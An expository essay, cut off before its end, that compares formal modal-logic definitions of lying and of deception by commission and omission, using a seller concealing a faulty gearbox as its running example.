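# Defining deception by commission and by omission in modal logics of action, belief and causation

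## What has to be defined, and the logic of belief, intention and communication

Deception is causing someone to form or keep a false belief. Philosophers since Augustine have argued about which acts count, and whether keeping quiet can be one of them, without settling on a single definition. In the late 1990s logicians and computer scientists began to offer definitions written as formulas. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich 2016) reviews these definitions and connects them with the practical worry that programs trading or negotiating over open networks cannot assume that incoming messages are honest. Most of the formulas belong to modal logic, which adds operators such as "a believes that" and "a intends that" to the ordinary logic of "not", "and" and "if".

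A seller, a, is selling a used car to a buyer, b, and p is the sentence "the gearbox is sound". The seller believes that p is false. He can tell the buyer that the gearbox is sound. If she already assumes that it is, he can say nothing. Or he can show her a genuine, accurate receipt for a recent service and let her infer that the gearbox is sound. In each case, the gearbox is failing and she drives away believing p. It is natural to say that he deceived her in all three cases, although he lied only in the first.

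According to the philosopher James Edwin Mahon in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), a lie requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false. The receipt doesn't meet the second condition, and silence meets the first only if it already has an agreed meaning. For example, a Californian court treated the silence and unraised hand of a prospective juror, Eric Meza, as the answer "no", and so as perjury. Deceiving has neither requirement, since people can deceive with packed suitcases, borrowed uniforms, true remarks or silence.

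### Lying can fail, deceiving cannot

Deceiving, unlike lying, requires a result. Suppose the buyer is a mechanic who heard the gears grind as the car pulled up. The seller tells her the gearbox is sound, and she does not believe him. He has lied, but this is only attempted deception. Mahon, following Gilbert Ryle, calls "deceive" a success verb, meaning that it applies only when a certain effect comes about, as "cure" does and "treat" does not. "Lie" is not a success verb, because it would be strange if a statement counted as a lie only when the listener was gullible enough to believe it.

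Lying also differs from deceiving in that a lie can turn out to be true. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, which Mahon cites, a prisoner tells his guards that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but the comrade happens to be there. On the traditional definition the prisoner lied, but he deceived nobody about where the man was. Similarly, the seller who called the car's gearbox sound has still lied if it turns out to be good. Mahon gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Modal logics have had operators for belief and intention for decades, but causing is harder to formalize.

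Deception is hard to define partly because a seller can deceive by staying silent. A speaker deceives by commission when he does something that causes the hearer to form or keep a false belief, such as saying what he believes is false. He deceives by omission when he lets the hearer form or keep a false belief by failing to do something, such as saying what he believes is true. Showing the receipt counts as commission because it is something the seller did. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan drew this distinction in 1977 and used it in sorting deceptions into eight kinds.

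### Possible worlds

Ordinary propositional logic can express that the gearbox is unsound, but not that the seller believes so while the buyer does not, because the truth value of p does not determine whether anyone believes p. The standard remedy is to use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. In 1962, Jaakko Hintikka became the first to base a theory of knowledge and belief explicitly on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), his leading idea is that any attitude of this kind divides the possible worlds into those that accord with it and those that do not. If the buyer's only opinion about the car is that the gearbox is sound, then every world with a sound gearbox accords with her beliefs, whatever the state of the tyres.

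An accessibility relation keeps track of this. It is a set of arrows between worlds, one set for each agent. An arrow for b from world w to world u means that u is compatible with everything b believes in w. The operator then gets its truth clause:

B_a φ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world that a's arrows reach from w.

Here φ stands for any formula, including one that already contains operators, so B_aB_b p ("a believes that b believes that p") needs no new rule. Operators with an "at every world" clause behave like the box, □, which means "necessarily" in logic, and they differ from one another only in their arrows.

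Two worlds are enough to represent the sale in which the buyer ends up believing p. The gearbox is failing in w1, the actual world, and sound in w2. The sign ¬ means "not".

| World | Is p true there? | a's belief arrows lead to | b's belief arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 (actual) | no | w1 | w2 |
| w2 | yes | w2 | w2 |

B_a¬p is true at w1 because the seller's only arrow from w1 leads back to w1, where p is false. B_b p is also true at w1 because the buyer's only arrow from w1 leads to w2, where p is true. The buyer therefore believes p in a world where p is false. In the picture, a mistaken belief means that the world she is in is not among the worlds she considers possible.

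Longer formulas work the same way. B_bB_a p is true at w1 because her arrow leads from w1 to w2, and his arrow from w2 leads back to w2, where p is true. So she also believes that he believes the gearbox is sound. She thinks she is in w2, where the car is good and the seller is honest. B_aB_b p is also true at w1, so he correctly believes that she believes the gearbox is sound. If the buyer had not made up her mind, the table would need arrows for b from each world to both worlds, and neither B_b p nor B_b¬p would be true anywhere.

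### The logic BIC

*A Formal Account of Dishonesty* (Sakama, Caminada and Herzig, 2014) combines three such operators in a logic called BIC, after their initials. B_a p means that a believes p, I_a p that a intends that p, and C_ab p that a communicates p to b. Each operator has its own arrows, but all three share the same truth clause. The axioms restrict how the arrows may run, and belief has four of them. In the table, ∧ means "and", ⊥ is any contradiction, and p ⊃ q is the material conditional, which is true whenever p is false or q is true.

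| Axiom | Formula | In words | Condition on the arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | (B_a p ∧ B_a(p ⊃ q)) ⊃ B_a q | a believes what follows from a's beliefs | none |
| D | ¬B_a⊥ | a's beliefs are consistent | at least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | B_a p ⊃ B_aB_a p | a believes that a has the beliefs a has | if arrows run from u to v and from v to w, one runs from u to w |
| 5 | ¬B_a p ⊃ B_a¬B_a p | a believes that a lacks the beliefs a lacks | if arrows run from u to v and from u to w, one runs from v to w |

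Together they make up the system KD45, which the textbook *Logic 2* presents as a common choice for belief. Axiom K makes every agent believe all the consequences of what it believes, an idealisation known as logical omniscience. KD45 lacks the axiom T, here B_a p ⊃ p, according to which whatever a believes is true. Logics of knowledge include T, but its absence matters for deception because with T nobody could be wrong about a gearbox. *Logic 2* drops T for belief because beliefs can be false, and *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (2011), a study of how lies change what people believe, prefers belief operators to knowledge operators for much the same reason.

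Intention and communication obey only K and D, the system KD. For communication, K means that whoever communicates a message also communicates its consequences. A seller who says that the gearbox is sound and the tyres are new has also communicated that the gearbox is sound. D means that nobody communicates a contradiction, so whoever communicates p does not at the same moment communicate ¬p. The communication operator C_ab also expresses silence. If p stands for "the gearbox is sound", the seller is silent about p when C_ab p and C_ab ¬p are both false, which means that his communication arrows reach at least one world where the gearbox is sound and at least one where it is not. A rule of BIC makes agents communicate every logical truth at all times, so a seller who says nothing still communicates to the buyer that the gearbox is either sound or not sound. Sakama and colleagues defend the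 rule by arguing that all agents share the same logic, and they need it for the axioms to match the models.

Six further axioms, the bridge axioms, connect the operators. Four of them give agents correct beliefs about what they themselves do and do not intend or communicate. The other two connect communication with intention. By the first, C_ab p ⊃ I_aC_ab p, a intends to communicate whatever a communicates, so BIC excludes slips of the tongue. This is a mild idealisation. The second, ¬C_ab p ⊃ I_a¬C_ab p, is a much stronger one, because it implies that a intends not to communicate whatever a does not communicate. A seller who simply forgot to mention the gearbox would therefore have intended not to mention it. This does no harm to a theory of lying, because liars speak, but in a theory of deception by omission it removes the difference between an oversight and a deliberate silence.

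### A lie in symbols

With these operators Sakama and colleagues define a lie from a to b that p:

C_ab p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ I_aB_b p

In this definition of lying, the seller communicates p to the buyer, believes that p is false, and intends that she believe p. It follows the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which has four conditions: a statement, an addressee, the speaker's belief that the statement is false, and the intention that the addressee believe it. C_ab p covers the first two. Heidenreich adds a fifth condition, that a definition of lying must not require the lie to succeed. Of the modal definitions of lying in the review, only this one, which Sakama and co-authors first published in 2010, meets all five. Barry O'Neill's 2003 formula, C_ab p ∧ B_a¬p, does not, because his notion of communication includes only an intention that the hearer believe the speaker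 is sincere. Martin Caminada's 2009 formula does not mention a hearer.

The intention clause is the one that philosophers contest. A crime boss tells a henchman, whom he knows to be an undercover agent, that there are no informers in the organisation. He cannot intend the agent to believe this, but he does intend the agent to believe that the boss believes it. Sakama and colleagues therefore offer a second definition, whose last clause is I_aB_bB_a p. They also describe a woman who gets rid of a telephone salesman by falsely saying that she has something on the stove. She need not care whether he believes this, so long as he believes she cannot talk. Other philosophers reject the clause altogether. Mahon, in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*, counts Thomas Carson, Jennifer Saul and Don Fallis among those who hold that a lie needs no intention to deceive. One of their cases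 is the guilty witness who says "I did not do it" despite overwhelming evidence, expecting nobody to believe him. These objections do not affect the car sale, where the seller wants the buyer to believe p because he wants her money.

In the communication clause, Sakama and colleagues let C_ab p stand for any method of informing, in words or otherwise, whereas Mahon requires conventional signs used to make a statement. A man wearing a police uniform he has no right to wear may therefore count as a liar in BIC, while for Mahon he is only a deceiver. The difference matters little here, since the definition of deceiving has to cover both kinds of communication.

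### What the formula leaves out

In the definition, B_b p occurs only inside I_a, as the content of the seller's intention, so no clause concerns what b actually believes. For example, in a third world, w3, the gearbox is failing, as in w1, but the buyer is the mechanic who heard it grind.

| World | Is p true there? | a's beliefs | b's beliefs | a's intentions | a's communication to b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
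| w1 | no | w1 | w2 | w1, w2 | w2 |
| w2 | yes | w2 | w2 | w1, w2 | w2 |
| w3 | no | w1 | w3 | w1, w2 | w2 |

These arrows satisfy all the conditions of BIC. (The full model also needs arrows for b's intentions and for the other directions of communication. Sending all of them to w2 is allowed, and they play no part.)

At w3, his communication arrow leads to w2, where p is true, so C_ab p holds. His belief arrow leads to w1, where p is false, so B_a¬p holds. His intention arrows lead to w1 and w2, and the buyer's belief arrow from each of these leads to w2, so B_b p is true in both and I_aB_b p holds at w3. He is therefore lying at w3, but the lie fails because her belief arrow from w3 leads back to w3, where p is false, so B_b p is false there. At w1 the same three clauses hold and B_b p is true, so she believes what he told her.

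The seller's entries in the rows for w1 and w3 are identical, because his beliefs, intentions and communication are the same whether or not the buyer believes him. Any formula that depends only on these must therefore have the same value in both worlds. The seller also cannot tell the two worlds apart. At w3 his belief arrow leads to w1, where the buyer believes p, so he wrongly thinks he has convinced her. Sakama and colleagues prove that a liar always believes that he is lying, which follows from the axioms that give agents access to their own beliefs, intentions and messages. No such theorem can hold for deceiving, because deceiving also depends on what the hearer believes.

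O'Neill adds the missing belief by defining deception as I_aB_b p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ B_b p. The seller intends the buyer to believe p and believes that p is false, and the buyer believes p. Sakama and colleagues find this "rather odd", since it makes the seller a deceiver whether or not he has done anything. Putting C_ab p back in does not help much. Suppose the buyer's brother inspected the car and told her, wrongly, that the gearbox was fine. She trusts her brother and ignores what the seller says. The seller has lied and she believes p, but he has not deceived her about it. Heidenreich has a similar case, in which an estate agent dresses as an expert and the customer believes he is one only because a friend said so.

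World w1 fits the sale equally well with or without the brother, because the arrows show what each party believes, intends and communicates, but not why. Adding a sentence letter for "the brother said so" would show that he gave his opinion, but not that it convinced the buyer. Sakama and colleagues conclude that deception needs a logic that can express causes and effects. Something must be added to the lie and B_b p to make a formula that is true when the buyer believes p because of the seller and false when she believes it because of her brother. The addition must also connect the seller's silence with a belief the buyer already held when she came to the sale.

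## Deception as bringing about a belief

Adding an operator for agency is one way to connect the seller with what the buyer believes. E_a p means that agent a brings it about that p, so E_aB_b p means that the seller brings it about that the buyer believes the gearbox is sound. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something so or making it not so. Twentieth-century philosophers revived it mainly to state legal and moral duties. Logicians of deception took up the version from a 1977 book by Ingmar Pörn.

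### What "brings it about" means

Pörn's operator combines two conditions. E_a p is true at w if and only if

- p is true at every world in which a does at least as much as a does at w, and
- p is false at some world in which a does the opposite of everything a does at w.

On Pörn's definition, a brings about p when what a does guarantees p, and p might not have held without a's action. Pörn rejected a stronger second condition, on which p *would* not have held. Suppose the claim that the gearbox is sound also appears on a card in the windscreen, which the buyer might or might not have read. Without the seller's word she might still have believed the claim, so on the stronger condition he did not bring about her belief. On Pörn's condition he did, which seems the better answer.

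Belnap complains that nobody in this tradition has made clear which worlds the two conditions refer to. In the sale, for example, the opposite of saying that the gearbox is sound could be saying nothing or admitting that the gearbox is failing. If the buyer arrived believing p, she would have kept that belief had the seller said nothing, but lost it had the seller admitted the fault. Whether the seller's lie brings about her continued belief therefore depends on whether worlds where the seller admits the fault count as opposites.

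A more concrete version appears in work by Sergot (2008), in *The logic of unwitting collective agency*. It resembles Pörn's operator but has a different semantics, which starts from a situation and considers every outcome that could follow. Two further operators describe these outcomes. [a]p means that p holds in every outcome in which a acts the way a actually does, and [alt]p means that p holds in every outcome whatever. Then:

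E_a p = [a]p ∧ ¬[alt]p

The second half need not mention a acting differently. If p holds whenever a acts this way, any outcome without p must be one in which a acts in some other way. (Sergot's formulas describe transitions between states, so B_b p here is short for "this ends with b believing p".)

Suppose the buyer has no opinion about the gearbox and trusts the seller. She will believe it is sound if he says so, and stay undecided if he says nothing. When he says it is sound, E_aB_b p is true. But if the brother has already convinced her, she ignores the seller. She will believe p whatever the seller says, so [alt]B_b p is true and E_aB_b p is false. The operator thus distinguishes two sales that looked the same in the logic BIC.

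The guarantee is hard to meet because most liars cannot be sure that the hearer will believe them. If the buyer might have doubted the same words, there is an outcome in which the seller speaks as he does and she does not believe p. Then [a]B_b p is false, and so is E_aB_b p, even if she actually believes the lie. The only way to avoid this result is to make her trust part of the starting situation.

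E_a has logical properties that matter for deception. The success axiom, E_a p ⊃ p, holds because the actual outcome is one of those in which a acts as a does. E_aB_b p therefore implies that the buyer believes p, as it should if "deceive" is a success verb. Agents also do not bring about what was unavoidable, so [alt]p implies ¬E_a p. In particular, no agent brings about a logical truth.

An agent does not bring about everything that follows from what the agent brings about. In Belnap's example, a person who sees to it that an injured man is bandaged does not thereby see to it that there is an injured man. Similarly, B_b p implies ¬B_b¬p, because belief is consistent, but a seller can bring about B_b p without bringing about ¬B_b¬p if the buyer would never have suspected the gearbox anyway. Getting someone to believe a falsehood is therefore different from stopping her from believing the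 truth, although anyone who believes the falsehood also lacks the true belief.

E_a also allows more than one agent to bring about the same thing. Sergot imagines two agents leaning on a spring-loaded door, each strong enough to keep it shut alone. Both bring it about that the door stays shut, since it might have sprung open if neither had pushed. Similarly, if the seller and his business partner both vouch for the gearbox, and the buyer would have believed either, both bring about her belief. Sergot's stronger operator for sole responsibility also requires that p might have been false even if everyone else had acted the same way. Neither man meets this condition, so a definition of deception that used the stronger operator would not count either of them as deceiving her.

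### Deception as part of fraud

In 1998 Firozabadi, Tan and Lee used E_a to define deception as a component of fraud. They also used H_a p, "a attempts to bring it about that p", an operator from earlier work by Santos, Jones and Carmo. It lacks the success axiom, so a can attempt to bring about p while p remains false. They offer four formulas, which Heidenreich sets out:

| | a does not believe p | a believes that p is false |
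|---|---|---|
| a brings about b's belief | ¬B_a p ∧ E_aB_b p | B_a¬p ∧ E_aB_b p |
| a attempts to bring about b's belief | ¬B_a p ∧ H_aB_b p | B_a¬p ∧ H_aB_b p |

Since belief is consistent, B_a¬p implies ¬B_a p, so each formula on the right implies the one to its left. The left-hand formulas also cover a seller who vouches for the gearbox without ever having had it checked. When the trusting buyer believes the lie, the formulas in the top row are true. When the buyer is the mechanic who heard the gears grind, only the formulas in the bottom row are true. Firozabadi, Tan and Lee call the seller deceptive even then. This makes sense for people who want to keep fraud out of trade procedures, since they also want to catch failed attempts, but it counts attempted deception as deception.

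As Sakama and colleagues describe the account, an agent commits fraud by violating an obligation and deceiving another agent into believing that it has been met. A seller whose contract requires a sound gearbox commits fraud if he delivers a failing one and persuades the buyer that it is sound. The same lie would be deception but not fraud if he had no obligation concerning the gearbox.

Heidenreich judges these formulas against five conditions drawn from the philosophical literature. The deceiver must believe that p is false, or at least not believe p; there must be someone he deceives; he must intend to deceive; he must give her evidence from which she concludes that p; and she must end up believing p. The two formulas with E_a do not require the intention or the evidence, and those with H_a also do not require that she end up believing p.

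Both gaps make the definition cover cases it should exclude. Suppose the buyer overhears the seller telling another customer on the telephone that "the gearbox is fine", and does not realise that he means a different car. The seller believes that the gearbox in the buyer's car is failing, and he has brought about her belief that it is sound, so B_a¬p ∧ E_aB_b p is true, but he had no idea that she was listening. Sergot designed his operator to cover such unwitting effects. Some philosophers, including Jonathan Adler, accept that deception can be unintentional, though Heidenreich finds that most do not.

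Adding the intention I_aB_b p does not repair the formula. The seller may already intend her to believe p because he plans to lie to her in five minutes, yet the telephone call produces the belief by accident. Or he might produce it by putting a drug in her coffee, without giving her any evidence. E_aB_b p is true in each case because it specifies the agent and the result but not the means.

Firozabadi and Jones do name a means in another formula, which Sakama and colleagues report:

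¬B_a p ∧ E_a(Δ, B_b p)

Here Δ stands for "the document or information is delivered to b", and the second conjunct means that a makes b believe p *by* bringing about Δ. They offered this as a definition of lying. Sakama and colleagues reject it because it requires the lie to succeed and meets none of their conditions for lying. It is more promising as a definition of deceiving, because deceiving does require success and the two-place operator ties the belief to the delivery. But the definition then depends on an account of "by" that explains when a delivery produces a belief and when it merely comes before one.

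### Signs and messages

Jones and Firozabadi (2001) tried to supply the evidence by way of convention. Their definition uses O p, "it ought to be that p", which here means roughly that p holds if things are as they should be. It also uses an operator for "counts as", written here as ↝_s, where s is an institution with its own rules. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, contrast counting as with causing. Shooting a man causes his death, whereas a priest's gestures count as marrying a couple only because a church has a rule that makes them so. In the car trade, a seller's assurance could count as a sign that the gearbox ought to be sound. With m for the sign, the definition is:

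¬B_a p ∧ E_aB_bE_a m ∧ (((E_a m ↝_s O p) ∧ B_bE_a m) ⊃ B_b p)

In the spoken lie, m is the assurance. The seller does not believe p, and he brings it about that the buyer believes he has given the assurance. Under the last conjunct, if giving the assurance counts as a sign that the gearbox ought to be sound, and the buyer believes that he gave it, then she believes p. By the success axiom, the second conjunct implies B_bE_a m, so B_b p follows if the trade has a rule that giving the assurance counts as such a sign.

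Heidenreich finds only one condition missing, the intention to deceive, and treats that as a minor fault because philosophers dispute it. This assessment is too generous if the conditional is the material one. The rule appears only in the "if" part, so the conditional is true whenever no such rule exists. For example, if the seller whistles, he does not believe p, he brings it about that the buyer believes he has whistled, and no custom of the trade gives whistling any bearing on gearboxes. All three conjuncts are then true, even though she may believe nothing about the gearbox. The conditional is also true once the brother has convinced her, simply because B_b p is true, even though the seller's assurance had no effect on her.

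Georg Meggle's definition of 2000 replaces the sign with a message and includes the intention:

I_aB_b p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_a(C_ab m ⊃ B_b p) ∧ (C_ab m ⊃ B_b p)

The seller intends the buyer to believe p, believes that p is false, and communicates m. He also believes that if he communicates m she will believe p, and he is right. In the spoken lie, m is p itself. With the service receipt, m would be "the car has had a recent service", which is true, so the definition allows for deceiving with the truth. Heidenreich objects that the definition requires communication, which philosophers do not require for deceiving.

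Heidenreich also reads the last two conjuncts as claims about what the message *causes*. With a material conditional they are much weaker. Since C_ab m is true, C_ab m ⊃ B_b p is true exactly when B_b p is. In BIC agents know what they communicate, so by the same reasoning B_a(C_ab m ⊃ B_b p) comes to no more than B_aB_b p. Meggle's formula then reduces to:

I_aB_b p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ C_ab m ∧ B_aB_b p ∧ B_b p

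Every part of this is true when the buyer believes her brother and ignores the seller, and the seller thinks he has convinced her. World w1, which fits the sale with or without the brother, satisfies it. Even a silent seller can satisfy it if m is "the gearbox is sound or it is not", because in BIC he still communicates logical truths.

O'Neill's formula, I_aB_b p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ B_b p, is Meggle's without C_ab m and B_aB_b p. It can be true of a seller who has done nothing. Meggle's extra conjuncts require that the seller says something and believes that she believes p, but not that she believes p because of what he says.

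None of these definitions contains ¬p, either. If the seller is mistaken and the gearbox is sound, his lie can satisfy any of them even though the buyer ends up with a true belief. Like the prisoner in Sartre's story, he has deceived nobody about the gearbox. Adding ¬p to the definitions solves this particular problem.

### Whether agency operators can express silence

Sergot's definition does not require an agent to move or speak. In one of his examples, two agents stand at opposite ends of a table with a vase on it. One lifts his end, the other does not, and the vase slides off and breaks. Sergot leaves open whether the one who lifted brought this about, or the one who failed to lift, both, or neither.

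Keeping quiet can also be a way of acting. Suppose the buyer arrives believing p, would believe the seller if he admitted the fault, and can't learn of it from anyone else. She then goes on believing p whenever he keeps quiet, but she might have stopped. E_aB_b p is therefore true of the silent seller, as it is of the liar. It is reasonable to hold him responsible, but the formula does not distinguish deception by commission from deception by omission.

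The verdict also changes if a mechanic in the next bay knows about the gearbox, might speak up, and would be believed. The seller's silence then no longer guarantees the buyer's belief, so E_aB_b p is false even if the mechanic says nothing. Two other formulas look better suited to omission. The first, ¬E_a¬B_b p, means that a does not prevent b's belief. The second, E_a¬E_a¬B_b p, means that a brings it about that a does not prevent b's belief, which is how both Belnap and Sergot represent refraining.

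| What happens | B_b p | E_aB_b p | ¬E_a¬B_b p | E_a¬E_a¬B_b p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and mechanic keep quiet | true | false | true | true |
| Only the mechanic speaks | false | false | true | true |
| Only the seller speaks | false | false | false | false |
| Both speak | false | false | false | false |

Not preventing the belief is too common to count as deception. A baker in another town who has never heard of the car doesn't prevent the buyer's belief, and neither does almost anyone else alive. Belnap similarly remarks that you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but that you did not see to this "failure" either. In Sergot's logic, a refrains from preventing the belief exactly when a does not prevent it but had a course of action that would have. The baker does not refrain in this sense, because nothing he could have done would have changed the buyer's mind.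 His not preventing her belief was therefore unavoidable, and an agent does not bring about what is unavoidable.

Belnap's own operator, "sees to it that", refers back to an earlier choice, and one of his diagrams shows how chance can remove the opportunity to refrain. If the seller sets out to meet the buyer but her train does not run, he has neither told her about the gearbox nor refrained from telling her, because he never had the chance to do either.

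Refraining is not enough for deception by omission. In the second row of the table, the seller refrains, but the buyer is not deceived because the mechanic has told her the truth. In the first row, the mechanic refrains just as the seller does. Adding B_b p, B_a¬p and I_aB_b p excludes the second-row case, and also excludes the mechanic if he does not care what the buyer believes. But the enlarged formula is still true of a seller who lies aloud, because he too fails to prevent her belief when admitting the truth would have prevented it.

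The formula also does not identify anything that the seller kept back. He could have prevented the buyer's belief by telling her about the gearbox or by letting her drive the car up a hill. Suppose he tells her that the gearbox is failing, but in a tone meant to make her think he is joking, and does not let her drive the car. If a test drive would have shown her the fault, he has refrained from preventing her belief even though he has withheld no message.

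Later definitions therefore include speaking or not speaking in the formula. Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, start from Pörn's logic and define deception by commission and by omission separately, using an operator F_a for letting a belief continue. Sakama and colleagues use the causal consequence operator ⇒ to link the dishonest act or silence to the belief. Leturc and Bonnet (2020), in *A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations*, restrict "brings it about" to effects that the agent produces deliberately.

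## The causal consequence operator and its axioms

Sakama and colleagues connect the lie with the belief by a new connective, ⇒, and read p ⇒ q as "q is a consequence of p". With LIE_ab p as shorthand for their definition of a lie, C_ab p ∧ B_a¬p ∧ I_aB_b p, the seller deceives the buyer by lying when this formula is true:

LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p

In words, her belief that the gearbox is sound is a consequence of his lie. Three other definitions replace the lie with other kinds of dishonesty, including withholding information. Unlike E_aB_b p, the formula for lying specifies what the seller did, so it excludes the cases of the drugged coffee and the misunderstood telephone call.

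The authors call their treatment informal and do not pursue the details of the logic. They state one axiom and one truth condition. The axiom is:

(p ⇒ q) ⊃ (p ∧ q)

Under their truth condition, p ⇒ q is true at a world exactly when q holds in all the worlds "selected in terms of the given world in which p is true". They credit the axiom to *Formal Logic of Action*, Gabriel Sandu's 1986 licentiate thesis at the University of Helsinki. They refer readers to that thesis for the operator's other formal properties, and also to the 2010 paper by Sakama and Caminada, whose logic of action and belief derives from Pörn's *On the Nature of Social Order* (1989). The operator therefore comes from the same tradition as E_a.

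Under the axiom, deception requires success, because LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p implies that the seller lied and that the buyer believes p. It does not imply that p is false, so this definition, like the earlier ones, needs ¬p added.

A lie fails to deceive when LIE_ab p is true but LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p is false. This happens if b does not believe p, like the mechanic who heard the gears grind, or if b believes p but not as a consequence of the lie, like the buyer with the brother. Whether ⇒ distinguishes her from a buyer who trusts the seller depends on its semantics.

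### Why "if" and "and" are too weak

Heidenreich prints the 2010 definitions with a plain arrow, →, which also appears in Meggle's formula. In the 2010 definitions, the arrow is best understood as the consequence sign ⇒, though a reader could easily take it for the material conditional. Sakama and colleagues write the material conditional as ⊃ and cite the 2010 paper for the properties of ⇒.

The difference is large. LIE_ab p ⊃ B_b p is equivalent to ¬LIE_ab p ∨ B_b p, where ∨ means "or", so it is true of every seller who does not lie. Take one who honestly admits that the gearbox is failing:

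1. He communicates ¬p, so C_ab ¬p is true.
2. Nobody communicates a contradiction in BIC, so C_ab p is false.
3. LIE_ab p has C_ab p as a conjunct, so LIE_ab p is false.
4. A material conditional with a false "if" part is true, so LIE_ab p ⊃ B_b p is true.

The honest seller would therefore count as a deceiver, and so would the baker in another town, who has never said anything to the buyer. The conditional is false only when someone lies and the buyer does not believe p, so everyone except a liar she doesn't believe would count as deceiving her.

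Conjunction avoids this result, since LIE_ab p ∧ B_b p requires a lie. It still gives the wrong answer about the brother.

| What happens | LIE_ab p ⊃ B_b p | LIE_ab p ∧ B_b p | Does the lie deceive her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He lies and she believes him | true | true | yes |
| He lies and she does not believe p | false | false | no |
| He lies, but she believes p only because of her brother | true | true | no |
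| He admits the fault and she believes him | true | false | no |
| He says nothing and she has no opinion | true | false | no |

The first and third rows have the same entries in both columns, although the right answers differ. In both sales he lied and she believes p, so any connective whose value depends only on whether its two parts are true would have the same value in both. The truth condition for ⇒ therefore has to refer to other worlds.

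### Which worlds to select

Selected worlds are a standard tool for analysing sentences about unreal situations. To judge whether the buyer would have believed the seller if the seller had lied, one looks at worlds where the seller lies and which otherwise differ as little as possible from the actual one. Sakama and colleagues do not specify how to select worlds for ⇒. Their phrase "in which p is true" is also ambiguous, since it could describe the selected worlds or the given world.

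Suppose p ⇒ q is true when q holds in every selected world where p holds. Then the axiom does not follow. If an honest seller admits a fault in the goods to a trusting buyer, she still believes p, that the goods have no fault, in all the selected worlds where he lies instead. LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p is therefore true in the actual world, where he could have deceived her but told no lie, and she has no false belief.

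If the phrase describes the given world instead, p ⇒ q requires p to be true there, which gives half of the axiom. The other half, q, follows if the given world is one of the selected worlds. But the selected worlds may now include some where the seller keeps quiet, and q must be true in those too. A trusting buyer has no opinion about the gearbox in such worlds, so the formula is false even though the seller deceived her. The buyer with the brother believes p in all of them, so the formula is true even though the seller did not deceive that buyer.

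The readings combined do yield the axiom. Suppose that p is true in the given world and in every selected world, and that the given world is one of the selected worlds. Then p ⇒ q implies p directly, and it implies q because q is true in every selected world, including the given one.

The combined condition can still fail if it selects too few worlds. In David Lewis's 1973 semantics for "if" sentences, no other world resembles the actual world as closely as the actual world itself, so when p is actually true, the condition selects only the actual world. Then q is true in every selected world exactly when q is actually true, and p ⇒ q becomes equivalent to p ∧ q. The definition of deception by lying becomes LIE_ab p ∧ B_b p, which is O'Neill's definition with communication added. Sakama and colleagues' objection to O'Neill, that the belief need not result from anything the deceiver did, would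 also apply to their own definition. Since p ∧ q is equivalent to q ∧ p, the seller's lie would be a consequence of the buyer's belief whenever her belief was a consequence of his lie.

Selecting more worlds where the seller lies prevents the collapse, but the condition still doesn't test what would have happened without the lie. Suppose the selection includes worlds where the buyer is in a more suspicious mood. If she doubts him in one of them, LIE_ab p ⇒ B_b p is false even though the lie actually worked. The condition then tests how reliable the lie was, much like the guarantee in E_a. The buyer whose brother convinced her believes p in every mood, so the condition holds for her even though she ignored the lie.

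### Adding a "but for" clause

Lawyers often test for causation by asking whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Sakama and colleagues do not include such a clause, but adding one avoids both the failure of the axiom and the collapse into conjunction. On the amended condition, p ⇒ q is true at w if and only if

- p and q are both true at w, and
- q is false at some world selected for ¬p, that is, some world where p is false and which otherwise differs as little as possible from w.

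The axiom follows from the first line. The operator does not collapse, because p and q can both be true even when the second line fails. In the brother's case, the buyer still believes p in the closest worlds where the seller does not lie, so her belief is not a consequence of the lie. A trusting buyer with no earlier opinion stays undecided in those worlds, so her belief is a consequence of the lie.

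The word "some" follows Pörn's weaker condition, so the lie still counts as producing the buyer's belief even if the buyer might otherwise have read the card in the windscreen. The amended operator is also easier to satisfy than E_a, since it does not require the lie to guarantee the belief. The lie still deceives a buyer who might have doubted the seller's words but in fact believed them.

Much now depends on the worlds selected for "he does not lie". LIE_ab p is a conjunction of three parts, and it is false if any one of them is. In some worlds he does not lie because he says nothing. In others he says the same words and believes them. If only worlds of sincere error are selected, the buyer believes p in all of them, and the clause gives the absurd result that the lie made no difference. The buyer responds to what he says, and his private opinion of the gearbox does not affect her. A safer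 formula moves his belief and intention outside the causal claim:

LIE_ab p ∧ (C_ab p ⇒ B_b p)

Here he lies, and her belief is a consequence of what he communicated, so the worlds to compare are those where he does not tell her that the gearbox is sound.

Sakama and colleagues want their definition to cover a buyer who already believes p, and they write that the lie then contributes causally to her continuing to believe it. But if the seller had said nothing, she would probably still have believed p, so the "but for" clause does not hold. It holds if she has asked about the gearbox and would find silence suspicious. Otherwise it holds only if the selected worlds include some where he admits the fault.

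Including those worlds makes some ignored lies count as causes of belief. A buyer who ignores a seller's praise of his car may still believe him if he confesses a fault, since he has no reason to invent one. Suppose the buyer with the brother is like this. In worlds where the seller confesses, she gives up her belief, so the lie she ignored now counts as a cause of it. But her belief persisted because he didn't confess, and he could have failed to confess without lying. Comparing the lie with silence therefore tests for deception by commission, while comparing it with a confession also detects deception by omission. A single rule for selecting worlds cannot cover both comparisons without blurring this distinction.

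### Which inferences hold

One way to characterise a causal connective is to work out which familiar inferences it allows. Sergot and Craven do this for the rules of another formalism, nonmonotonic causal theories, by treating them as a kind of conditional logic. For ⇒, the three most important inferences are ones that hold for the material conditional: strengthening the antecedent, contraposition and transitivity.

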